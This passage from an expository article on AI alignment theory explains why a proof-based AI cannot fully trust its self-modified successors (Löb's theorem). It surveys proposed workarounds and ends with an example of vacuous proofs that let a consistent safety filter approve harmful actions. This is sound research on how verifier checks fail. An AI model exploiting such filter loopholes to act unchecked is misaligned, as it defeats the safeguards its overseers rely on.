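The obstacle remains even for actions that T can prove unsafe. T has a short proof that adding 500 litres is unsafe, but it cannot prove that it has no proof that adding 500 litres is safe. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so "T does not prove Safe(add 500)" implies that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. The machine can therefore prove that 500 litres would flood the cellar and still be unable to prove that its successor's filter will reject 500 litres.

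Fallenstein and Soares locate the gap precisely in their suggester-verifier model, where the machine must prove that an action has at least as much expected utility as the default. For a rewrite, it is enough to prove two things:

1. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the present machine's default.
2. Whatever the successor observes, the action it takes is at least as good as its default.

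The first is a fact about the environment and may well be provable. For the second, the machine can prove that the successor either takes the default or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good. People justify the design with this same argument, and its last step is that whatever T proves is true. If T could prove that step for every observation and action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that every action is at least as good as the default. The default would then be the worst policy available, which is absurd because someone chose it for its safety.

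In this model, keeping the old program also counts as choosing a successor. A machine that switches itself off by default could not use this argument to justify staying on with its program unchanged.

The obstacle does not apply to proofs that the machine already has. For any particular list of lines p, T proves "if p is a proof of S in T, then S". If p is a proof, T can prove S by the same steps, and if it isn't, T can prove that it isn't by checking the lines. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this explicit reflection and traces it to a 1938 lecture by Gödel. A machine with enough time could therefore run its successor's proposer on every possible observation, collect the proofs and verify them one at a time. But a machine that can work out all its successor's decisions beforehand gains little from having one. The usual reason for a rewrite is that the new program will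 find proofs that the old one would not, so the old one has to approve those proofs without seeing them.

### Why a Gödel machine cannot rule out a lucky fallback

In a Gödel machine, the obstacle affects both sides of the comparison between rewriting and carrying on as before. If the machine carries on, it remains a Gödel machine with the same theory, so to prove that a rewrite is better, it has to prove something about how well it would perform without the rewrite.

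Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine cannot rule out that its future self is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might accept any action, if its searcher happened to find a proof that uses the contradiction. The action might be terrible, but it might also be the best one available. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, the present machine would have to rule out that last case, and it cannot, because doing so would require a proof that its own theory is consistent.

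Schmidhuber's relaxed test, which only requires the rewrite to be at least as good, helps little. The machine would have to show that the rewrite matches whatever its future self might do, including following the best possible policy. It could still approve a rewrite that provably leaves its behaviour unchanged, such as a new sorting routine with the right timing.

None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's theorem that any rewrite the machine makes is optimal, since a machine that makes no rewrites also satisfies the theorem. Fallenstein and Soares's argument is informal and depends on the machine being unable to predict what its searcher will find. If the machine can calculate every step the searcher will take in the next hour, it can rule out an accident during that hour, but not afterwards.

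### Adding the missing trust as an axiom

If T cannot prove its own consistency, the designers cannot solve the problem by adding it as an axiom. There are two ways to add it, and neither lets the machine certify its own reasoning.

The designers can add the sentence "T is consistent" to T as an axiom. If T is sound, the new theory, T⁺, is sound as well. But the machine and its successor will now both use T⁺, and the new axiom covers only T. The machine needs "T⁺ is consistent", which T⁺ cannot prove. Adding that sentence gives T⁺⁺, which has the same problem, and so on. *The Unprovability of Consistency* combines all the theories in this sequence into one, and Gödel's theorem applies to that theory as well.

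Alternatively, the axiom can refer to the theory that contains it, as in "this theory, including this axiom, is consistent". Gödel's method makes such an axiom possible. The resulting theory proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding the axiom therefore introduces a contradiction even if T was sound. Because an inconsistent theory proves every statement (the principle of explosion), the filter lets the machine add 500 litres.

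A more modest proposal leaves T alone and changes the test, so that the machine accepts a proof of "if T is consistent, then Safe(a)". This is the same as requiring a proof in T⁺. It works well for a single action, and people who rely on T already assume that T is consistent. But to approve a successor that uses the same test, the machine must show that what T⁺ proves is true, and Löb's theorem applies to T⁺ as it did to T.

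### A safety test that every action passes

Another idea is to let the machine count a proof of safety as a kind of safety. The designers define a new property, OK(a), to mean

Safe(a), or □OK(a)

so that an action is OK if it is safe or if T proves that it is OK. The definition refers to itself, but Gödel's method allows that. The machine acts on a proof of OK(a). It can now approve its successor easily: the successor acts only on proofs of OK(a), and if T proves OK(a), then a is OK by definition.

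A chain of such proofs need not end in a real proof of safety, though the hope is that it must. By the second half of the definition, T proves "if □OK(a), then OK(a)" for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T then also proves OK(a) for every action a, so the machine can add 500 litres to the tank or 50 kg of chlorine to the pool.

OK(a) closely resembles a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether such a sentence is provable, and Löb found his theorem while showing that it is. Safe(a) does not affect the result, because the other half of the definition is enough for the proof.

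The fault in this scheme is its test for whether an action is OK, which is no longer connected to the water level. The scheme does not make T inconsistent or even unsound. T proves that adding 500 litres is OK, and this is true because a proof in T is one of the two ways for an action to be OK. The checker also works correctly.

A related test accepts an action if T proves it safe, or proves that T proves it safe, and so on to any finite depth. This test doesn't collapse in the same way, but it faces the same obstacle. The machine can show that its successor will act only on a proof that the action is provably safe at some depth. It must then infer that such a depth exists, which is again a step from "T proves it" to "it is so". That step can fail in a consistent but unsound theory such as PA*, which proves that a number with a certain property exists although no number has that property.

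### The tower that collapses

Since a theory cannot prove its own soundness, one might try an endless series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory's axioms include the soundness of the next. All of them contain ordinary arithmetic. For every statement S, T₀ has the axiom "if T₁ proves S, then S", T₁ has the same axiom about T₂, and so on. A machine that uses T₀ can then approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂. No theory in the series has an axiom about itself.

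Unfortunately, the theories are too much alike:

1. Take any proof in T₀ and raise every index in it by one. An axiom about T₁ becomes an axiom about T₂, which is an axiom of T₁. The result is therefore a proof in T₁.
2. A proof of 0 = 1 still ends in 0 = 1 after this change, because "0 = 1" contains no index.
3. Both facts are simple matters of rewriting symbols, so T₀ can prove them. T₀ therefore proves "if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ proves 0 = 1".
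4. T₀ has the axiom "if T₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
5. From lines 3 and 4, T₀ proves that T₀ does not prove 0 = 1. By Gödel's theorem, T₀ is inconsistent.

The same argument applies to every other theory in the series. Some partly successful schemes keep the tower and weaken the axioms so that line 3 no longer follows.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox is a reason to doubt that a less formal machine could trust its successors without trouble, even though the attempts so far fail for reasons that look peculiar to formal logic. Suppose a machine's only goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step the machine can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The default action is to press.

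Pressing has a utility of 1. Waiting has whatever utility the machine's next choice turns out to have. Now the proposer suggests waiting and offers this argument:

1. At the next step, the machine will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses, the goal is achieved, and waiting now was worth 1.
3. If it waits, its checker must have accepted a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. What the machine proves is true, so waiting is again worth at least 1.
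4. Either way, waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

This conclusion is what the filter requires, so the machine waits. At the next step the same argument is available, so it waits again. It never presses the button, although at every step it can justify believing that the button will be pressed later. Each justification relies on the next, and the series never ends.

The informal argument is correct when there is a deadline. If the machine must press the button by step 10, waiting at step 10 has no value. A reliable machine will therefore press at step 10 if it has not already, so it may wait at step 9. Without a deadline, waiting does not clearly fail at any step.

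In a suggester-verifier machine, line 3 depends on self-trust. The four lines can become a formal proof in a theory with the axiom "what this theory proves is true". If the machine uses ZFC instead, line 3 has no proof, so the checker rejects the suggestion and the machine takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. They conclude that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

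Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system Christiano and colleagues designed in 2013 to avoid the obstacle runs into almost the same paradox. The four-line argument requires only that a machine rely on its successor's reasoning about as much as on its own.

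### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

Even if a machine could prove within its own theory that the theory is consistent, the proof would be no reason to believe that it is. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. An inconsistent theory proves every statement it can express, including "this theory is consistent", so the proof is certain to exist if the theory is inconsistent.

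A theory that meets Gödel's conditions proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. A machine that finds such a proof in its own theory has therefore learned that the theory contains a contradiction, and it should switch to its fallback action at once.

A theory's proof of its own inconsistency is not reliable either. PA* contains PA and proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves itself inconsistent. But PA* is consistent if PA is.

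A consistency proof from outside a theory could in principle be more convincing than one from within. Hilbert hoped to prove strong theories, such as the set theory ZFC, consistent in a much weaker theory that dealt only with finite strings of symbols and that hardly anyone doubted. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why this fails. ZFC proves everything the weaker theory proves, so if the weaker theory proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A stronger theory can often prove a weaker one consistent, but someone who doubts ZFC is unlikely to be reassured by a proof that assumes ZFC and more.

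Some theories nevertheless prove something called "consistency" about themselves. For a safety filter, it matters whether an inconsistent theory would pass the same test.

### Rosser's definition of proof

Barkley Rosser introduced a different notion of provability in 1936. A statement S is provable in Rosser's sense if some number codes a proof of S and no smaller number codes a proof of "not S". In a consistent theory, the same statements are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary sense, because S and "not S" can't both have proofs.

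PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. Some number n codes a known proof of "not 0 = 1", and PA can prove that no smaller number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore come after a proof of its negation and would not count. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022) notes that PA can prove this for every provability formula of Rosser's type.

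But an inconsistent theory would usually pass as well. A very long proof of a contradiction has a very large code, so the proof of "not 0 = 1" still comes first and the Rosser statement is still true. Artemov calls the method a "syntactic trick". The Rosser statement is about the order of proofs and does not imply that the theory has no contradictions.

Rosser's definition also makes it harder to reason about a successor. Gödel's theorem follows from D1, D2 and D3 together, so a Rosser formula must violate at least one of them. Logicians have constructed some that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3, but none can satisfy both. Without D2, a machine cannot assume that acceptable proofs of "if S then U" and of S combine into an acceptable proof of U, because a refutation of U might have a smaller code than the proof does. Most long safety proofs combine steps this way many times.

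### Willard's weak theories

Dan Willard instead kept the usual definition of consistency and weakened the theory until Gödel's argument no longer went through. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes axiom systems that can partly verify their own consistency "via an axiomatic declaration of self-consistency". Adding such a self-referring axiom to a theory like PA makes it inconsistent, but some of Willard's theories remain consistent with one.

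The best-known of these theories can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product. Roughly speaking, the usual proof of Gödel's theorem combines and transforms the codes of proofs, which produces very large numbers, and a theory that cannot prove those numbers exist cannot carry out the argument. Such a theory can assert its own consistency for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of proof that does without modus ponens. Theories that can assert their consistency for ordinary proofs, with modus ponens, have to be weaker still, and cannot prove even that every number has a successor.

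Theories that prove their own consistency cannot be made much stronger. Willard cites combined work by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, and Wilkie and Paris showing that natural theories cannot prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs if they prove that every number has a successor. Willard also strengthened work by Adamowicz and Zbierski to show that natural theories cannot prove their consistency even for tableaux if they also prove that multiplication always has a result. Logicians have since found other theories that stay within these limits and prove their own consistency, including the one in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019).

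These restrictions are severe for a pool filter. Its controller multiplies flow rates by running times, and its successor may need to do so for quantities that nobody has fixed beforehand. Without modus ponens, the controller cannot prove a fact about the pump once and reuse it in later proofs, so some proofs become enormously longer. The declaration of consistency is also an axiom, so it is not evidence that the system is consistent. People have reason to believe it because Willard proved, in a stronger theory outside the system, that adding it introduces no contradiction.

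### Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency

Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes its usual reading, because he denies that "not □(0 = 1)" faithfully translates "PA is consistent". He also made this argument in an earlier paper, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024).

When people call PA consistent, they mean that no actual proof in PA ends in 0 = 1. Such a proof is a finite list of lines, coded by an ordinary number. Gödel's formula begins with "for all x", and PA's axioms cannot restrict x to the ordinary numbers. Some structures satisfy every axiom of PA but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Since PA does not prove Gödel's formula, the formula is false in at least one of these structures. In that structure, some extra element counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to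 no finite list of lines. Artemov concludes that the formula is stronger than consistency, and that PA's failure to prove it does not show that consistency is unprovable.

He therefore represents consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on. To prove a series, he requires a "selector proof" with two parts. The selector is a program s that, given any number x, constructs a proof in PA of the statement about x. The verifier is a single ordinary proof in PA that s always succeeds.

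Given a proof d, his selector finds an upper limit n on the complexity of the formulas in d. PA can define truth for formulas of complexity up to n. The selector uses this definition to construct a proof that every axiom in d is true, that each rule leads from true lines to true lines, and that 0 = 1 is not true. So d does not end in 0 = 1. A more complex d requires a larger n, and PA cannot define truth for all its formulas at once, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Gödel's formula.

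Artemov considers the objection that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. He replies that a consistency proof has an ordinary mathematical part, which people can follow and which would contain an error if the theory were inconsistent. The formal version in PA is meant to certify that the mathematical part uses no assumptions beyond PA. It is also a finite certificate that an independent checker can examine.

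The formal part is not enough by itself, as one of Artemov's own examples shows. In it, a selector first checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, the selector writes out the calculation that confirms this. If so, it uses the contradiction to derive "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" by explosion. PA verifies that this selector always succeeds, but it would also succeed for an inconsistent theory. Artemov excludes it because it does not come from a genuine mathematical argument, and he notes that preferring Gödel's formula to Rosser's also takes informal judgement. That is a fair reply in a debate about what consistency means, but a proof checker has no such judgement and would accept this selector as well as a genuine one.

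In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition is trivially true when W is T itself, but it fails for any sound T when W contains T and the axiom that T is consistent. Gadsby also shows that selectors for selectors add nothing, and does not say whether Artemov's series is the right translation of consistency.

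Artemov believes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. It does allow a machine to certify that any particular proof does not end in 0 = 1, but the machine could also check this by reading the proof's last line. To approve a rewrite, the machine needs one statement that covers all the proofs its successor will ever accept, and that statement must be about safety. A selector proof gives the machine "for every x, PA proves that x is harmless", but a rewrite requires "every x is harmless". Artemov stresses that his method does not infer the second from the first, because doing so would bring back Gödel's formula, which PA cannot prove.

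## Methods that let one version trust the next

Löb's theorem keeps a machine from concluding that an action is safe merely because a successor with the same theory will have proved it safe. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the name Vingean reflection for the wider problem of how a machine can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Logicians and AI researchers have found several ways around the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but all of them require someone to trust a starting theory or set of beliefs.

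### Descending theories

The simplest method gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA with some true axioms about the water tank. T₁ contains T₀ and also, for every statement S, the axiom "if T₀ proves S, then S". T₂ contains T₁ and the same axioms about T₁, and so on up to T₇. No theory in the list has such an axiom about itself, so Löb's theorem does not rule out this method.

A tank controller that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. It proves that the successor will act only on proofs of Safe(a) in T₆, and its own axioms then imply Safe(a). In the same way, the successor can approve a version that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the machine uses T₀ and has no trust axioms left. It can still run the tank, but it cannot approve another successor by this method.

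A machine that starts higher on the list can make more rewrites, but it still runs out. Logicians can extend the list past all the finite numbers, to a theory that contains all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A machine with that theory can approve a successor with any Tₙ, but it has to pick a particular n, and then n rewrites remain. Longer lists have the same problem. Their positions are numbered by ordinals, which continue counting past the finite numbers, and any descent through the ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

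The machine also loses some mathematical strength with each rewrite. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster, which grows new ones by fixed rules. The player eventually wins with any strategy. PA proves this for each particular hydra height, but not for all heights at once. PA with trust axioms about PA proves it for all heights. Suppose a program plays the game on a hydra of whatever height the user enters, and shuts off the pump when the game ends. T₁ proves that the pump will always shut off, but T₀ does not, so the last successor would reject a safe program that its ancestors could have approved.

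### Guarded trust axioms

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contains two schemes that do not run out. One of them repairs the collapsing tower, in which every theory had trust axioms about the next. Call the repaired theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on. Each contains T, and for every statement S, Uₙ has the axiom

if ψ(n), then (if Uₙ₊₁ proves S, then S)

Version n of the machine can approve version n + 1 once it has confirmed the condition ψ(n). If T is PA, ψ(n) can be "the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", which the machine confirms by examining that one number. The sequence of versions has no end, and no version is weaker than T.

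The original tower was inconsistent because T₀ could show that its own proofs carried over to T₁. With guards, that argument works only if every guard holds, which is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, and U₀ cannot prove that. But U₀ can prove that if every guard held, the argument would yield a contradiction. U₀ therefore proves that some guard fails, and hence that ZFC is inconsistent.

If ZFC is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, U₀ is unsound in much the same way as PA*, the consistent theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. A filter that used U₀ could therefore approve a program that leaves the pool heater on until it finds a contradiction in ZFC.

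The argument that U₀ is consistent assumes that T is sound:

1. Suppose U₀ proves 0 = 1. The proof has a first false line.
2. That line is not an axiom of T, because T's axioms are true. Nor does it come from a rule, because the rules lead only from true lines to true lines.
3. It must therefore be a guarded axiom. For such an axiom to be false, its guard must be true and U₁ must prove something false.
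4. The same reasoning applies to U₁, then to U₂, and so on. Every guard is therefore true, and ZFC is consistent.

A contradiction in U₀ would thus give a proof, in a theory only slightly stronger than PA, that ZFC is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules this out if ZFC is consistent. If T is not sound, line 2 fails, and the false line could be one of T's own axioms.

### Safety for an unknown number of steps

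The other scheme, parametric polymorphism, gives every version the same theory but limits how far ahead each safety claim reaches. The designers add a symbol k to T, with no information about it except that it is a whole number, possibly 0. Safe(a) now means that after action a the tank will not overflow in the next k steps. Call the full theory Tₖ. For every statement S(k), it has the axiom

if k > 0 and Tₖ proves S(k), then S(k − 1)

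The machine can then justify a rewrite as follows:

1. If k = 0, the claim covers no steps, so the rewrite is trivially safe for k steps.
2. If k > 0, the axioms about the tank show that nothing overflows during the one step it takes to install the successor.
3. The successor will act only on a proof in Tₖ that its action is safe for k steps. By the trust axiom, the action is safe for k − 1 steps.
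4. One step and k − 1 further steps make k steps, so the rewrite is safe for k steps.

The successor can use the same argument, and so can every version after it. If Tₖ is right about the tank, its conclusion holds for any k, so the tank will not overflow in the next ten steps or the next million. People can draw that conclusion from outside the theory, but the machine only ever proves safety for k steps.

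Induction on k shows why this theory can have axioms about itself. When k = 0, the trust axioms are trivially true because their condition fails. Now suppose all the axioms of Tₖ are true when k is some number n. Then everything Tₖ proves is also true when k is n. For k = n + 1, a trust axiom requires only that S(n) is true whenever Tₖ proves S(k), which follows from the previous step. The axioms can therefore be true for every value of k. The induction also needs the ordinary axioms of T to be true, so this argument too assumes that T is sound.

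The scheme avoids the procrastination paradox, in which a machine forever puts off pressing a button. To approve waiting, the filter would need a proof that the button will be pressed within k steps. That is false when k = 0, and Tₖ cannot rule out k = 0. The filter therefore rejects waiting, and the machine presses the button. However, the filter would also reject a claim that the tank will be full within k steps if filling it takes three steps. The scheme is better suited to guaranteeing that something never happens than that something gets done.

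### What happened in Botworld

Fallenstein and Soares presented the idea of an unknown k at a conference in 2014, and Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built it into working software. They used a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), which covers functions and sets as well as numbers. Inside the prover's own logic ("outer HOL"), they formally described the same logic ("inner HOL"). They then wrote an algorithm that proves a theorem linking each statement translated into inner HOL to the original. With that theorem and a proof that inner HOL is sound, the prover can derive S from "inner HOL proves S". By Gödel's theorem, proving the soundness of a logic as strong as the prover's own requires an assumption that the logic cannot prove. Fallenstein and Kumar then extended the method to implement the unknown k.

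Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, described the next stage in an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019). His team tried to apply the scheme in Botworld, a simulated world of robots whose programs can be changed, because they could check every detail there. They wanted to measure the gap between the theory and a working implementation, and found that it was wide. Existing provers gave little support for self-referential reasoning, and proving a theorem about several successive rewrites was "a massive undertaking". The team built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a proof and a prototype agent would require, but Kumar doesn't describe a finished agent in the interview.

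The requirement that "the successor acts only on valid proofs" takes one line on paper, but in a prover it becomes a theorem about a particular program, and every definition the program uses needs a counterpart in inner HOL. Botworld was also a favourable case, because its designers wrote its laws of nature. A pool controller would need the same theorem and an accurate description of pumps and water.

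### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Löb's theorem can limit a machine even when it delegates only the search for proofs. Suppose an assistant tells the pool controller that it has found a proof of Safe(a) in the controller's own theory. The controller cannot infer Safe(a) from the report, even if it has already established that the proof is valid. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, so it can never act on a proof that is too long to check.

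Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, deals with such cases by adding a predicate, "assertible", to the theory. As(S) means roughly that there is a perfect justification for S. Its axioms include these:

- If S, then As(S).
- If As(if S then U) and As(S), then As(U).
- If As(S or U), then As(S) or As(U).

Weaver leaves out the principle "if As(S), then S". He also does not assume that either a sentence containing As or its negation holds. With either principle, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction.

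The theory then proves that all its own theorems are assertible, because each axiom is assertible and so is anything that follows from assertible lines. Weaver adds a new rule that if S permits an action, so does As(S). The assistant's report implies As(Safe(a)), so the controller can act without fetching the proof.

This looks dangerously like the test "safe, or provably OK", which every action passed, but Weaver has a theorem limiting what can become assertible. If the base theory is sound, the extended theory never proves As(S) for a false statement S of arithmetic, nor As(As(S)), nor any longer finite chain of As applied to S.

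A successor that takes actions of its own is harder, because the machine has to vouch in advance for every decision it will make. One answer is to let the successor prove theorems and never act, which for a rewrite means protecting part of the code from change. Weaver's other answer gives version i of the machine a number dᵢ, with

dᵢ = dᵢ₊₁ + 1

All the versions use the same theory. Version i acts only if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible dᵢ times over, as in As(As(As(goal))) for three. Version 2 will therefore have a proof that gives d₂ layers when it acts. Since whatever the theory proves is assertible, version 1 can add one more layer, which gives the d₁ layers it needs to act.

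Ordinary whole numbers cannot satisfy these equations, since they would have to go down by one forever. The theory can still be consistent, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the equations. Weaver suggests thinking of d₁ as an unspecified, very large number and calls the system "admittedly nonstandard". He assumes without proof that a version of his soundness result holds for the enlarged theory.

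### Starting from an unsound theory

All these schemes add axioms to a base theory and remove none. If the base theory is inconsistent, the result is inconsistent too, and the machine approves every action and every successor. But a consistent base is not enough either. Used as the base, PA* wrecks each scheme in a few lines, because it proves its own inconsistency:

- With descending theories, T₀ is now PA*, and T₁ has the axiom "if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T₁ also proves the first half, so it proves 0 = 1. Every theory above it is inconsistent as well.
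- With guarded axioms, U₀ proves that U₁ proves 0 = 1, because U₁ contains PA*. U₀ can also confirm its own guard, so it proves 0 = 1.
- With an unknown k, Tₖ proves "if k > 0, then 0 = 1", and therefore that k = 0. The theory stays consistent, but every action is safe for zero steps, so the filter accepts them all.
- With assertibility, the theory proves As(0 = 1), as Weaver points out. As(S) then follows for every S, and his rule permits every action.

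An ordinary filter that used PA* would have rejected 500 litres of water, but the machine accepts it once the designers add axioms that let it trust a successor. With these axioms, a false belief about proofs that had done limited damage lets the machine approve anything. Designers who doubt that their axioms are true therefore have a reason not to use these schemes.

A false axiom about the world, such as the reading of a gauge stuck at 60 litres, causes a simpler failure. The first version uses this axiom and passes it to the second, which passes it to the third. Each can correctly prove that its successor reasons as well as it does, yet any of them may overflow the tank. The schemes preserve the reliability of the starting theory from one version to the next, but they don't show that the theory was reliable in the first place.

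### Löb-safe logics of belief

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers machines that have beliefs and knowledge instead of formal proofs. In the usual logics of belief, a machine that believes S also believes that it believes S, which corresponds to condition D3 for provability. With self-referring sentences and the other standard rules, this gives Löb's theorem for belief. The same logics have an axiom that the machine never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem this axiom leads the machine to believe one.

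Ahrenbach removes the rule that a machine that believes S must also believe that it believes S. This gives two logics, and Löb's theorem does not follow in either. Both keep the axioms that the machine's beliefs are consistent and that whatever it knows is true. One replaces the removed rule with a requirement that the machine believe S only if its beliefs are compatible with its knowing S. The other requires only that the machine's evidence be compatible with S being known.

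The repair works for belief but leaves a different problem for knowledge. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "the machine does not know L":

1. If the machine knows L, then L is true, because whatever it knows is true.
2. If L is true, the machine does not know L.
3. So the machine does not know L.
4. That is what L amounts to, so the logic has proved L.
5. The machine knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows L, which contradicts line 3.

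Philosophers call this the knower paradox, and deriving it does not require the rule that Ahrenbach removed. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referring sentences, but allowing this one makes the paper's axioms for knowledge inconsistent.

A proof-based filter cannot use this repair, even for belief. A machine that has a proof can always confirm by calculation that it has one, so any ordinary proof checker satisfies D3. The logics also contain no theorem about successors. Their axiom that beliefs are consistent describes machines whose beliefs are already consistent, so it does not help determine whether a particular machine is one of them.

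### Trusting one's future beliefs

Kumar suggested in the 2019 interview that logical induction might handle self-reference better. This method, from a 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like prices in a market where simple programs place bets that pay out as proofs arrive. The method sets the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

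Trust in one's future beliefs can then be a rule about probabilities. Let P be the machine's probabilities today and Q a possible list of its probabilities tomorrow. In a variant that Demski and colleagues credit to Sam Eisenstat,

P(S, given that tomorrow's list is Q) = Q(S)

If the controller learned today that tomorrow it would be 90% confident in a new pump program, it should be 90% confident now. Its confidence today must also equal the average confidence it expects to have tomorrow. If its next calculation is equally likely to leave it 90% or 50% confident, it should now be 70% confident.

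This rule is weaker than "whatever my successor proves is true". The successor can be wrong, but the machine has no better opinion today to correct it with. The rule also does little to ensure that either opinion is accurate. A controller that is 99% sure that 50 kg of chlorine is harmless, and expects to stay 99% sure, fully satisfies it. Under Eisenstat's conditions, a machine can even be certain that its probabilities will never change, a solution that Demski and colleagues find unsatisfying.

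An ordinary logical inductor has its good properties only in the long run, and its early beliefs "can be almost anything". If the theory that settles the bets is inconsistent, it will eventually prove both a sentence S and its negation, so a bet on S has no correct price for the market to converge on.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an online draft, argued that a machine that maximises expected utility would keep choosing successors of the same kind if it trusted its future beliefs. The argument works only if that trust still holds when the machine also assumes it will take a particular action. A reader objected that logical inductors lack this property in general, since they never become certain of some true statements. The author replied that it was needed only for questions that would be settled the next day, but later became less confident of that too. The argument also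 fails if the machine ever tries an action at random, but a machine that never does may have nonsensical estimates for actions it has not tried.

### The tiling theorem of 2025

Demski and colleagues proved a firmer result for an idealised machine that follows updateless decision theory. A design "tiles" if a machine built that way has no incentive to change it, so the design repeats from one version to the next. For each observation, their machine picks the action with the highest expected utility under its original probabilities, or prior, without updating on what it has seen. They showed that, under five assumptions, the machine never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unmodified.

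Suppose that on Monday the pool controller could solder in a wire that will shut off the pump if an alarm sounds on Tuesday. The proof compares the wire with leaving Tuesday's decision open:

1. Soldering the wire is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder it, if the controller is going to shut off the pump on Tuesday anyway. The world reacts only to what the controller does.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a Monday action without rewiring and any response on Tuesday.
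3. The controller expects "whatever response is best in combination" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name.
4. The response that is best in combination is also the one that looks best on Tuesday alone.
5. The controller knows that it will choose the response that looks best on Tuesday, so it gains nothing from the wire.

The first line assumes that the environment is fair, and that each modification is limited to a single response to a single observation and cannot trigger further modifications. Replacing a whole program is well outside that limit. The third line is the most demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. A machine could satisfy it with a coherent prior and logical omniscience (already knowing every consequence of its beliefs), but no real machine is logically omniscient.

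The proof does not test whether the controller's prior is accurate. If the prior makes it 99% likely that 50 kg of chlorine improves the water, all five lines can still hold. The controller then adds the chlorine and finds no reason to change its program, so a design that tiles preserves its mistakes as well as its safeguards.

Giving the machine a logical inductor's beliefs would remove the need for omniscience but make the prior worse, because an updateless machine acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such a machine to act as if it had learned from its calculations whenever that would help. They suggest some conditions that might achieve this but have not yet proved a tiling theorem from them.

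A later online paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to fill this gap, though its theorems still need independent checking. It allows the machine to misjudge the value of its future choice by some amount ε and follows the error through the proof. The error does not grow:

value of a self-modifying action ≤ value of the best other action + ε

Misjudging which action is best adds more errors of the same kind. The paper then argues that a machine that learns from its rewards can make the average error over all rounds shrink towards zero. This requires the machine's estimates to come to match the rewards it receives, and its probabilities to be well calibrated on the comparisons that decide its actions. The main version also requires its choices after different observations to be statistically independent. One alternative drops this condition but requires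 the machine to explore.

These conditions replace omniscience with a long period of successful learning, during which the machine may have badly wrong beliefs. Even afterwards, an average that shrinks to zero allows mistakes to continue forever, provided they become rare. For example, large errors at rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on would total seven in the first million rounds. That might be tolerable if each rewrite changed one response, as the theorem assumes. But if a machine can replace its whole program, one such error could leave it unable to learn from the mistake. Demski and colleagues see a related limit on any machine that learns, which is that it cannot find out how good a permanent change to itself is because it never reaches a point when all the consequences are known.

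## Valid proofs that mislead a machine about its own choices

A filter can approve a harmful action even if its theory is consistent and its checker works correctly. This can happen when the proofs are about the machine's own choices, because a claim about what follows from an action can be true only because the machine does not take that action.

An "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, and logicians call it vacuously true. "If the pool controller adds 50 kg of chlorine, the water stays fit to swim in" is therefore true on any day the controller does not add 50 kg.

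Suppose the designers write the safety sentence in this form. They are confident in their filter, so they also add an axiom that the controller never adds more than 2 kg a day. The proposer suggests adding 50 kg and supplies this proof:

1. The controller never adds more than 2 kg (axiom).
2. The controller does not add 50 kg (line 1).
3. If the controller adds 50 kg, the water stays fit to swim in (line 2, because the "if" part is false).

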